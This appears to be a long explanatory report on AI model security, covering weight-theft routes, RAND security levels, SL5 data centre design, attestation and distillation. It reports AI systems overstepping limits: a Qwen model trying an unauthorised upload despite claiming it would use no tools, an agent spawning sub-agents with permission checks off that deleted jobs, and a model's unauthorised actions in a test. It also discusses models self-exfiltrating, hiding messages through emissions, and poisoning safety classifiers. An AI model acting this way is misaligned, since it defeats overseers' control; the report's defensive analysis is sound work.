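An incident in October 2026 shows how difficult it is to determine whether a model has been tampered with. The AI company Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting a security threat. The model instead tried to upload a test string to a storage address on Alibaba's cloud, after writing in its visible reasoning that it would not use any tools. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports that Cohere's sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted software, blocked the connection.

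The security company Check Point then replayed the moment 64 times, and the destinations varied (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). A simple backdoor would be expected to send data to a fixed address, so a confused agent guessing at a plausible address seems at least as likely an explanation, though a more complicated backdoor remains possible. A signature from Alibaba would not have helped, since nobody had suggested that the model came from anyone else.

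Microsoft and NVIDIA accept that checks before deployment can't remove all the risk, and recommend further controls on the running system, such as filters, access limits and human oversight. Attackers can target some of these too. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier of the kind that blocks dangerous requests. A sandbox that blocks outgoing connections is harder to subvert this way because it doesn't learn from data. Cohere's sandbox stopped the upload without anyone needing to know why the model had attempted it.

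## How model weights could be stolen and how well they are guarded today

Signatures and scans protect people from using an altered model, but they do little against theft, because a thief can copy the weights without changing them. To prevent theft, a developer has to guard every way of reaching the weights.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), by Nevo and five co-authors, is the usual starting point on this subject. It lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, sorts attackers into five classes and describes a security level to match each class. Companies and journalists still use this scale. According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, for instance, Anthropic's 2026 safety policy refers to RAND's fourth level in its recommendations to the industry.

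### The 38 routes

RAND included an attack route if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully. It also included a few routes that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and a few that several experts said states had used in secret.

Some routes involve zero-days, which are software flaws the maker doesn't know about or hasn't fixed. Others involve air-gapped networks, which are not connected to outside networks, or side channels, which are physical traces, such as timing or radio signals, that reveal secret information.

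| Type of attack | Routes |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Flaws that the victim hasn't patched; reported flaws with no complete patch; single zero-days; a large stock of zero-days |
| Using existing credentials (4) | Tricking staff; cracking passwords; using exposed credentials; expanding limited access |
| Undermining access control (4) | Weak encryption or authentication; deliberate backdoors in products; flaws in the code; secret material that a protocol depends on |
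| Going around the main defences (3) | Wrong settings; less secure copies of the data; less secure ways to log in |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Flaws in machine learning software; a compromised machine learning supply chain; prompts that make a system run code; model extraction; distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Reaching air-gapped networks; side channels; wiretaps |
| Physical access (7) | Reaching the machines directly; planting portable devices; reaching devices kept elsewhere; evading locks and guards; defeating hardware protection; armed break-in; military takeover |
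| Supply chain (3) | Services and equipment; outside code; vendors with access to information |
| People (5) | Bribery; extortion; planting job candidates; pressure through the organisation; access that the organisation itself approved |

Some of these attacks cost very little. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began when an attacker exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A patch for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

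Strong defences against one kind of attack don't make up for gaps elsewhere. A company with flawless software can still have its weights stolen if a researcher leaves a copy on a poorly protected server, or if someone bribes an engineer.

### Attackers and security levels

RAND defines the classes by what an attacker can put into a single operation. An intelligence agency normally belongs in the fourth class, but a few of the most capable states can mount a fifth-class operation against a target they consider important enough.

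| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources for one operation | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, basic encryption and training |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of all copies, hardware security keys, outside reviews |
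| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Central weight storage, restricted interfaces, approval by more than one person, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
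| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, highly trusted hardware suppliers, eight independent layers |

A company gets much of level 1 just by using modern cloud services. Level 2 is ordinary good practice applied everywhere. It isn't designed to stop insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

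At level 3, developers have to assume that the attacker already has some access, perhaps as an employee, so they reduce the number of people and programs that can reach the weights. Most researchers only need to run a model, so they can work through a narrow interface that returns the model's answers and never the files. RAND puts insiders and crime syndicates in the same class because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap.

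At level 4, developers stop relying on software at critical points. An intruder who takes over a machine can switch off a program that limits how fast data leaves the weight store, but a limit built into the hardware would still hold. Level 4 also calls for confidential computing, in which hardware keeps the weights encrypted or isolated even from the machine's operator. RAND thought confidential computing would be feasible soon but was not ready for production in mid-2024.

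RAND judged that nobody could reach level 5 in 2024 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. But much of the improvement at lower levels was achievable. RAND's press release (2024) listed seven measures that developers could complete within a year, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. None of the seven was common at the time.

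### How RAND made its estimates

The levels are based largely on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen of them worked at frontier AI companies, so the AI industry had a large part in designing the scale that people now use to judge it. The others included six national security officials, six people from the security industry and two specialists in insider threats.

RAND asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed by each route. For example, an amateur might have a below 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a developer's machine learning software, while the most capable state might have a chance above 80%.

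These scores estimate the chance that an attack on a hypothetical average technology company with level 1 security brings the attacker closer to the weights, not the chance of stealing a frontier model. If a theft takes three independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the whole operation succeeds only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). However, the scores describe a single operation, and an attacker can try again.

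The scores are also rougher than an average of 32 opinions would be, because most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on estimates they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. RAND showed the experts draft scores and held workshops to discuss them, which may have corrected errors but also made the opinions less independent. RAND then placed each defence in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on the matching route, and adjusted the result after more consultation.

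The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2, and differed over details of level 3. Above level 3, they disagreed about the basics. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a developer must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, and whether limits on outgoing data can work without severely disrupting normal use.

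RAND says its lists are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. The lower levels are a good summary of what security professionals already believe. Level 4 and especially level 5 are informed guesses about attackers whose methods are mostly secret. RAND suspects that the guesses, if wrong, underestimate the threat, partly because states develop techniques years before anyone else discovers them.

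### Where the companies stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below RAND's level 3. It attributed the ratings to two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify them, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. RAND doesn't certify anyone, so a rating like this is an assessor's judgement. RAND also defined its levels for systems, not companies, and a developer may guard one model better than another.

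Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at Anthropic and OpenAI, said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted by The Free Press Journal (2026). She now directs research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*, she says reaching a higher level would require air-gapping systems, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access, all of which would slow development and carry a real economic cost. She wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and its own security expertise.

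Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, put more of the responsibility on the companies, which she said "should frankly be required to do a lot more". RAND thanks her by name in the 2024 study, so her view isn't entirely independent of the scale.

Neither company offered a different rating in its published replies. ProtoThema reports that OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment and co-operation with government. According to ynet, an Anthropic spokesperson told the Financial Times that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of its development computers.

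Anthropic acknowledged limits to its protections in its August *Risk Report* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that document, explains that the company designed its protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that chain together unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could stop these attackers yet.

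It also expects guarding the weights to get harder. New computing capacity comes from several providers, some with weaker security than others, and models are improving faster than defences. As Anthropic makes it harder to misuse or copy its models through ordinary accounts, stealing the weights also becomes more attractive by comparison.

The company lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, and hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts. It redacted caveats on six of them without saying which, so outsiders can't tell how well the controls work in practice.

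Some of Anthropic's controls go beyond RAND's level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, points out that Anthropic lets only approved programs run on some systems, which is a level 4 measure. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data are a step towards another level 4 measure, but they are enforced in the network, while RAND calls for enforcement in hardware. Because each RAND level includes everything below it, a company can have several level 4 defences and still fall short of level 3.

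There is some dispute about whether Anthropic meets its own standard, which promises protection against corporate espionage teams. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that these must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, the cloud companies whose data centres Anthropic uses. A narrower reading, which is much easier to meet, would cover only partner employees who have physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights.

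The reported ratings don't cover Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies as a group at roughly level 3 but doesn't assess them individually. In all the policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies promise to protect weights against increasingly sophisticated attackers as models become more dangerous. But according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the frameworks of all five companies have "weak teeth", and some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides. These promises are about future security and give little evidence of what the companies have built, so it is mostly unknown how well Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI protect their weights.

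### Known thefts and leaks

RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Neither leak required a break-in at the developer. In 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA appeared online soon after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral leaked, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer.

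There is no publicly confirmed case of hackers breaking into a leading developer and taking the full weights of a closed frontier model. This is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that discovered a theft would also have commercial reasons to keep it quiet.

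Intruders have reached AI companies' assets other than model weights. In 2023 a hacker reportedly took private information about OpenAI's technology from its internal messaging system. In April 2026 contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key that let them use Anthropic's models. The key gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and says nobody reached the weights. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its coding tool.

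The best-documented insider case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. US prosecutors charged him in 2024 with sharing AI secrets with two Chinese companies. They said that, starting in 2022, he copied confidential material into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. They also said a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building while he was in China so that he would appear to be at work. A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

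Ding's files contained designs and methods for Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres. They did not include a finished model, so tight control of the weights would not have stopped him.

### Why know-how is harder to guard

A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise them, but the idea that made the model better may fit into a few lines of code. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, defines algorithmic insights as techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. It adapts the 2024 framework to protect these insights and identifies 44 routes by which they could be stolen, grouped into nine categories.

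Insights are spread across source code, documents, chat messages, experimental systems and people's heads. A visitor may pick one up from a screen, and a researcher can pass one on over lunch. Limits on outgoing data can't prevent either. A company also can't lock away every copy, because researchers have to understand an idea to use it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people know all of it. Suppose a new training method has four important parts. If 200 researchers know all four, a spy needs to recruit only one of them. If each part belongs to a separate team of 50, the spy needs a recruit in every team, and each attempt is another chance of getting caught. The drawback is that a researcher who could have improved the method may never see enough of it to do so.

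The five proposed insight security levels correspond to the same five classes of attacker. The first two mostly extend ordinary company security. The third adds formal classification of information, separate network segments and checks on insiders. The fourth and fifth could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of the measures might take years and need government support.

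Few AI researchers would accept a workplace like that, and competitors would gladly hire those who left. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't say which insights deserve such protection, leaving developers to weigh the value of each against the burden of protecting it. Some insights won't be worth much protection, because rivals may discover a technique themselves within months and would still need the chips to train a model with it. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, which is a good reason to secure weights first.

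### Attackers with AI

RAND classifies attackers by the people, money and time they have, and AI reduces the need for all three. The 2024 scores reflect what attackers could do then. If an AI agent can do work that used to take ten professionals several months, someone with $10,000 may be able to mount an attack that once cost far more. A company's weights could then become easier to steal even if its security stayed the same.

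A larger pool of capable attackers makes a successful attack more likely, even if no single group gets any better. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 groups can attempt a certain attack and each has a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. If AI lets 100 groups try, that chance rises above 99%.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes a hacktivist with stolen keys, several individuals after money and a state espionage operator. Each sustained a campaign against multiple victims that, a year earlier, would have required many skilled people. In a separate analysis of people using AI for cyber operations, Anthropic found that the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the study period. Both findings cover only activity that Anthropic detected, and the risk ratings are its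 own.

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new, and said good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

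Good practice in that sense roughly matches RAND's first two levels. So for now, AI seems to help attackers more against companies that neglect the basics than against those with advanced defences. But the agency was describing attacks on organisations of every kind, and frontier developers attract more determined attackers than most.

The speed at which attackers exploit new flaws may be the more immediate problem. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the average time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. RAND's level 1 includes "moderately frequent" software updates, which made sense when attackers needed months.

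AI probably helps attackers least with the methods of theft that are hardest to defend against. It can find flaws and write convincing messages to employees, but it can't enter a building, tap a cable or offer an engineer's family protection from the police. States still have the advantage in those methods, so a crime syndicate with good AI may come close to a state's hacking skills without gaining its spies or legal powers.

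AI agents inside a company can also act as insiders. In one incident from Anthropic's August report, an employee whose AI use nobody was logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. The company thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping those checks, though its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

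## Data centre designs that keep weights from leaving

A developer can reach the third of RAND's five security levels mostly by running its existing systems more carefully. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls that a developer can introduce in stages within six to twelve months. Level 5, which should stop the most capable states, needs buildings, networks and chips that take years to plan. Nevo writes that no facility today can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against such a state.

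*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what a data centre designed to keep weights from leaving would require. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. About 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data centre operators contributed to the technical work. The task force wants companies to be able to reach security level 5 (SL5) by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into operation within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only the measures that companies have to start early, such as construction and chip design, and leaves the rest to later versions.

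It assumes RAND's strongest class of attacker, helped by access to networks and suppliers that a state has built up over decades. It also assumes that the defender is a company close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Most of the design depends on this assumption, because a company can disconnect a model from the internet if it doesn't offer that model to the public.

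The model itself may also be a threat, since it could try to copy itself out of the data centre or sabotage research. Many defences against spies would also work against this, but the draft has no measures specifically for it. In *Security*, a talk given before the draft came out, Thiergart (2025) said that no design could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely and that containment would only delay its escape.

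### The isolated network and the weight enclaves

The design has an outer network that is air-gapped from the internet and from the company's ordinary systems. This network can include several sites, such as a data centre in one state and an office in San Francisco. It contains one or more weight enclaves, which are more isolated and are the only places where software can use the most sensitive weights directly. Each enclave has to fit in one facility.

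Suppose a researcher in the San Francisco office wants to change how a model is trained. She writes the code on the outer network, where she can experiment freely with less sensitive models. The enclave runs only approved, signed programs, so her code must pass testing and receive a digital signature before it can run there. Nobody can open an interactive session in the enclave to type commands and see the results, which is how many researchers normally work. Her results come back through a narrow channel.

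The same separation applies when an AI model does the research. The model stays in the enclave, but the experiments it writes run outside, on confined machines with few privileges, so untested code never runs next to the weights. Data from outside the company has to be screened in a separate staging area first, though Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening can't stop a sophisticated attacker.

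Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers. If one has a flaw or a backdoor, the other still protects the data. Both devices must meet level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. The NSA certifies stronger devices, but only the government and its contractors can get them.

These links connect parts of the outer network. Two enclaves may not have a direct network connection, so anyone moving a large amount of data between them has to carry it on encrypted drives.

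### The cap on outgoing data

Even with these barriers, something has to leave the enclave, or the model would be useless. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want a hardware limit on how much data can leave per second, as RAND does from level 4 upwards. The time a thief needs is:

time = size of the weights in bits / outgoing rate in bits per second

Copying a model's weights out of a data centre takes about 4.4 hours if they fill 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits) and the connection runs at 1 gigabit per second, a common speed for an office. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 185 days.

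A thief doesn't need an exact copy of the weights. Developers often shrink models by storing each weight less precisely, for example with 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the files a quarter of the size. This usually makes the model slightly worse, but a thief may accept a greater loss of quality than a customer would and can recover some of it with further training. A company should base its cap on outgoing data on the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief.

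| Outgoing rate | Full copy (2 terabytes) | Compressed copy (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5.1 years | 1.3 years |

The draft doesn't set the cap, because the right number depends on the size of the model and on the attacker. 46 days is a short time for a state that can spend years on one operation. But guards and monitoring software have more chances to notice a longer theft, and the model loses value in the meantime. If open models trail the best closed ones by several months, a thief who needs 1.3 years may end up with a model worse than the open ones available by then.

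The bandwidth cap protects only large files. At 1 megabit per second, a 10-kilobyte description of a new training method would get out in less than a tenth of a second. The draft also assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs the company needs, and calls for other controls when they are not. A 200-gigabyte model could be copied out at the same speed in under three weeks, even without compression.

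A company can stay within a low cap on outgoing data by deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer, or by combining the results of many experiments into one summary. It could also have its strongest model send out only a plan and leave the detailed work to weaker models on the outer network.

### Why a public service needs a different design

A popular chatbot can't save bandwidth this way. Suppose a service sends its users 10 million tokens per second at about 32 bits each, or 320 megabits per second. Under the 1-megabit-per-second cap, it could send only 31,250 tokens per second, about 0.3% of what its users want. If the company raised the cap to 320 megabits per second, the full 2 terabytes of weights could leave in about 14 hours and the compressed copy in three and a half.

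Those are the fastest possible times, because they assume the thief takes over the whole connection, which would cut off every customer. A careful thief might hide the weights in 1% of the traffic. The compressed copy would then take about two weeks to send on the 320-megabit connection and nearly 13 years on the 1-megabit connection.

Splitting the service across 100 sites would lower each site's cap to 3.2 megabits per second. But every site would need its own copy of the weights, and a thief with access to several sites could take a different part from each.

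Another approach is to check that outgoing text is the model's own output. A language model's answer depends on its weights, the user's input and the random numbers that the software uses to choose each token. If the company records the random numbers, a separate machine can rerun a sample of requests and check whether it gets the same answers. Text that secretly encoded pieces of the weights would mostly fail this test. However, the checker has to tolerate small mismatches because different chips round numbers slightly differently, and a patient thief could hide a little data in those mismatches. The checker also needs access to the weights, so it has to be protected too.

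Thiergart and colleagues ask companies to look for hidden messages and unusual traffic as well as capping the rate at which data leaves. But the think tank FAI warns that monitoring methods that work in ordinary corporate networks may be infeasible at the volumes AI systems handle. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said it was an open question whether a company at level 5 could keep answering requests at all.

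RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for facilities that run finished models but don't train them. It divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, hardware devices that let data through in only one direction. Engineers would also use mathematical proofs to check that the most important components meet their specifications. RAND thinks developers could build such a facility now with proven technology. But its software would be fixed, and few people or networks could connect to it, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. These restrictions make the design unsuitable for a company with hundreds of millions of customers, though a defence ministry might accept them.

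Nevo also wants to begin with small sites that run models without training them. These sites would let engineers test the technology, and a company could use them in an emergency if it discovered after training that a model was too dangerous to keep anywhere else.

### Shielded buildings

A skilled eavesdropper can sometimes reconstruct secrets from a computer's faint radio signals or from changes in its power use. Intelligence agencies call the defences against this TEMPEST. The draft borrows these defences, and much else, from ICD 705, the American rules for rooms where agencies handle their most closely held secrets.

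The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Every entrance has two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Guards must respond to an alarm within five or fifteen minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets.

The racks that hold the weights need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power, across a wide range of frequencies. Thiergart and colleagues argue for shielding the racks as well as the building because an advanced model might deliberately vary a machine's emissions to send messages. They also require hardened, alarmed conduits for enclave traffic that leaves the secure area, even when it is encrypted. The intelligence agencies' rules require this only for unencrypted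 traffic.

Ordinary data centres have little of this protection. According to FAI, existing standards rarely recommend enough protection against emissions except for classified work. How much an AI company needs is still uncertain. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether the racks need the full 100 decibels, whether an enclave needs its own building or only its own room, or how to separate power and cooling systems that several secure areas share.

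A more basic weakness is that the company's own security chief would certify the building while answering to executives who want it open on time. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether private self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. An outside inspector with the power to refuse approval would be more convincing, but would need the skills to judge a kind of building nobody has built before.

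### Vetting and the two-person rule

The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office work to handling the weights as a custodian. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, which the US government uses for security clearances. Candidates for the top two levels also go through interviews, and so do their references. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

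Obligations increase with access. Staff at the third level must report foreign contacts, those at the fourth must give notice of travel, and custodians must accept restrictions that continue after they leave the job. Only custodians may enter the secure areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be inside at all times. Two people, at least one of them a custodian, must also approve sensitive operations on the weights. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone.

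If a foreign intelligence service had recruited 1% of the staff at random, only about one in 10,000 randomly chosen pairs would consist of two recruits. But a real service would try to recruit two people who work together, so NIST's general security catalogue, on which the draft builds, suggests rotating the pairs.

Vetting is one of the weakest parts of the plan, because a private company can't search intelligence files to see whether an applicant has met a foreign agent. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited and think companies may need government help. According to Just Security, a presidential memorandum from June 2026 directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies, and lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the forms of support.

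Ordinary government clearances would not solve the problem. Thiergart considers the process too slow for the AI industry. The industry also employs many engineers who aren't US citizens, perhaps in positions that nobody else could fill, and the draft doesn't settle how to screen them to an equivalent standard. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely a company can monitor its staff.

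American officials have suggested a simpler rule: barring foreign employees from using frontier models. Just Security reports that industry objections kept it out of a June executive order. The ban would be quick to apply, but it would exclude some of the people who build the security systems and would not stop an American recruited to steal weights.

### Confidential computing and what attestation proves

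Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. At that moment, an administrator with full control of the machine could normally read them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by running the calculation in a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. ITU-T (2026), the standards arm of the UN's telecommunications agency, lists Microsoft's Azure, Alibaba Cloud and Apple among those that use it for AI.

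The owner of the weights needs proof that the protection is working before sending the decryption key. This proof is called attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the process then runs as follows:

1. When the machine starts, the hardware takes a measurement, essentially a hash, of the software it has loaded.
2. The key's owner sends a random number that nobody has used before.
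3. The chip signs the number together with the measurement.
4. The owner checks the signature, confirms that the manufacturer hasn't revoked the chip's certificate, and compares the measurement with the approved version.
5. If everything matches, the owner sends the decryption key in a form that only this protected program can open.

The fresh number stops an attacker from replaying an old, valid answer. If someone has changed the software, the measurement doesn't match and the key isn't sent.

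Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes an open standard based on this process, which the security company OPAQUE released in September 2026. The standard is for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own machines. A developer can set conditions for decryption and later withdraw access. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers. The 91 public tests use artificial evidence and skip the cryptographic check of the AI chip, so passing them shows that the program's logic works but not that a particular data centre is secure.

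Attestation is similarly limited because it proves only that someone holding a genuine chip's key signed a particular measurement. It doesn't prove that the approved software is free of flaws or that the key is still inside the chip. An attacker who has extracted the key can sign whatever measurement the owner expects, and Help Net Security notes that a valid signature can't reveal the extraction.

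Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on confidential computing hardware. These attacks generally require access to the machine itself. An attacker might place a device on the connection between a processor and its memory, or infer secrets from tiny changes in power use. Manufacturers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to stop. This leaves a serious gap when the weights run in somebody else's building, because the building's owner can handle the machines. In a level 5 facility, guards and the two-person rule would make these attacks harder, but the assumed attacker may have recruited a guard.

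Thiergart and colleagues identify other gaps. They want an AI chip to protect its own memory even if an attacker controls the rest of the server. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, that protection depends partly on a secure area in the server's main processor, so a flaw there could expose the AI chip too. They also want chips to encrypt their connections to each other, detect tampering and be able to erase their secrets.

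Signed code doesn't prevent every leak either. Suppose one approved operation copies a block of memory and another sends results out of the chip. Both are necessary, but an intruder who controls their order might copy a block of weights and then send it out as a result. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current chips have no defence against it.

One proposal for keeping weights from leaving a data centre is to have the chip accept operations only in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. Another is for engineers to combine many small operations into a few larger programs and verify that none of them leaks data, alone or together. A company could do the second without the chipmaker's help, but its software would be more complicated to write.

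Most of the other features must be designed into the chip before manufacturing begins, so a company that asks for them once the chips are on sale is years too late. Someone at the factory could also add a hardware backdoor that bypasses all protections. The draft calls for testing a sample of chips on delivery, but samples miss rare problems. If one chip in 1,000 were compromised and a company tested 500, it would have only about a 39% chance of testing a compromised one, and even then it might not recognise the backdoor.

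### Distributed training and slower research

Restricting each enclave to one facility may conflict with how companies train their largest models. When chips at several sites train a model together, they normally exchange updates every few seconds, and those updates are far too large for a tight cap. Thiergart and colleagues say that training across sites might become infeasible. They speculate that the sites could instead work separately and exchange updates once a day on encrypted drives.

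Couriers could carry enough data in that scheme, since 2 terabytes a day matches a 185-megabit-per-second connection, but each site would train for a whole day without learning from the others. Couriers would also bypass the cap, so security would depend on the encryption and on the people who carry the drives and hold the keys. A network connection would be more convenient, but Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether any number of encryption devices could protect a long-distance link against a major state.

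Researchers would also work more slowly if they had to wait for tests and signatures before trying an idea on the best model. Thiergart said in 2025 that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She also doubted that leading engineers would move to a data centre in the desert, so the draft lets them connect from secure offices in cities.

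The draft does not estimate the cost of these measures. Nevo expects full-scale sites to cost tens of billions, and a company's research would also slow by an unknown amount. Practical trials could help measure that slowdown. According to MATS, an AI safety training programme, the task force is building mock level 5 data centres in coordination with frontier companies.

Official standards are at an earlier stage. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft published for NIST in July, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) look for security gaps in AI data centres, starting from what is known about supercomputers. The agenda of a workshop at NIST (2026) included talks on the SL5 draft and RAND's level 3 standard.

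### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pre-training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as people intend, and that no incident had prompted it. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he will extend the delay if progress by January isn't good enough.

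Earlier pauses in training had followed incidents. Nolan (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British security test. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks in August.

Some of Anthropic's new security work resembles the SL5 design. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. It plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its methods as well as its weights. It is also replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude, and moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects.

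Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei considers that number typical of what AI tools are uncovering across the industry. The number shows that the company searched hard, but outsiders can't tell how much safer the weights are without knowing how serious the flaws were or how many remain.

They can't check the delay itself either. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company alone decides when the work is finished. Anthropic had already told investors in a securities filing on October 26 that it was postponing pre-training by more than a month to protect its weights better. Because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, the blogger believes that the company did postpone something.

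Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. How much the delay protects against theft depends on what Anthropic builds before the new weights exist.

In six weeks a company can fix software, reduce the number of people with access and move work to restricted clusters, but it can't put up a shielded building or get a chipmaker to redesign a chip.

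## Copying a model through its own answers

Any company that sells access to a model has to send the model's answers out of its data centre. A competitor can train its own model on those answers, a technique called distillation, without access to the original model's weights.

### From prompts to a new model

In the version of distillation that Google researchers introduced in 2015, a small "student" model learned to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gave to every possible answer. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that outsiders can't do this with a commercial model because the API doesn't reveal those probabilities. Most people now use "distillation" to mean a simpler method, in which a developer trains a model on the text of the teacher's answers.

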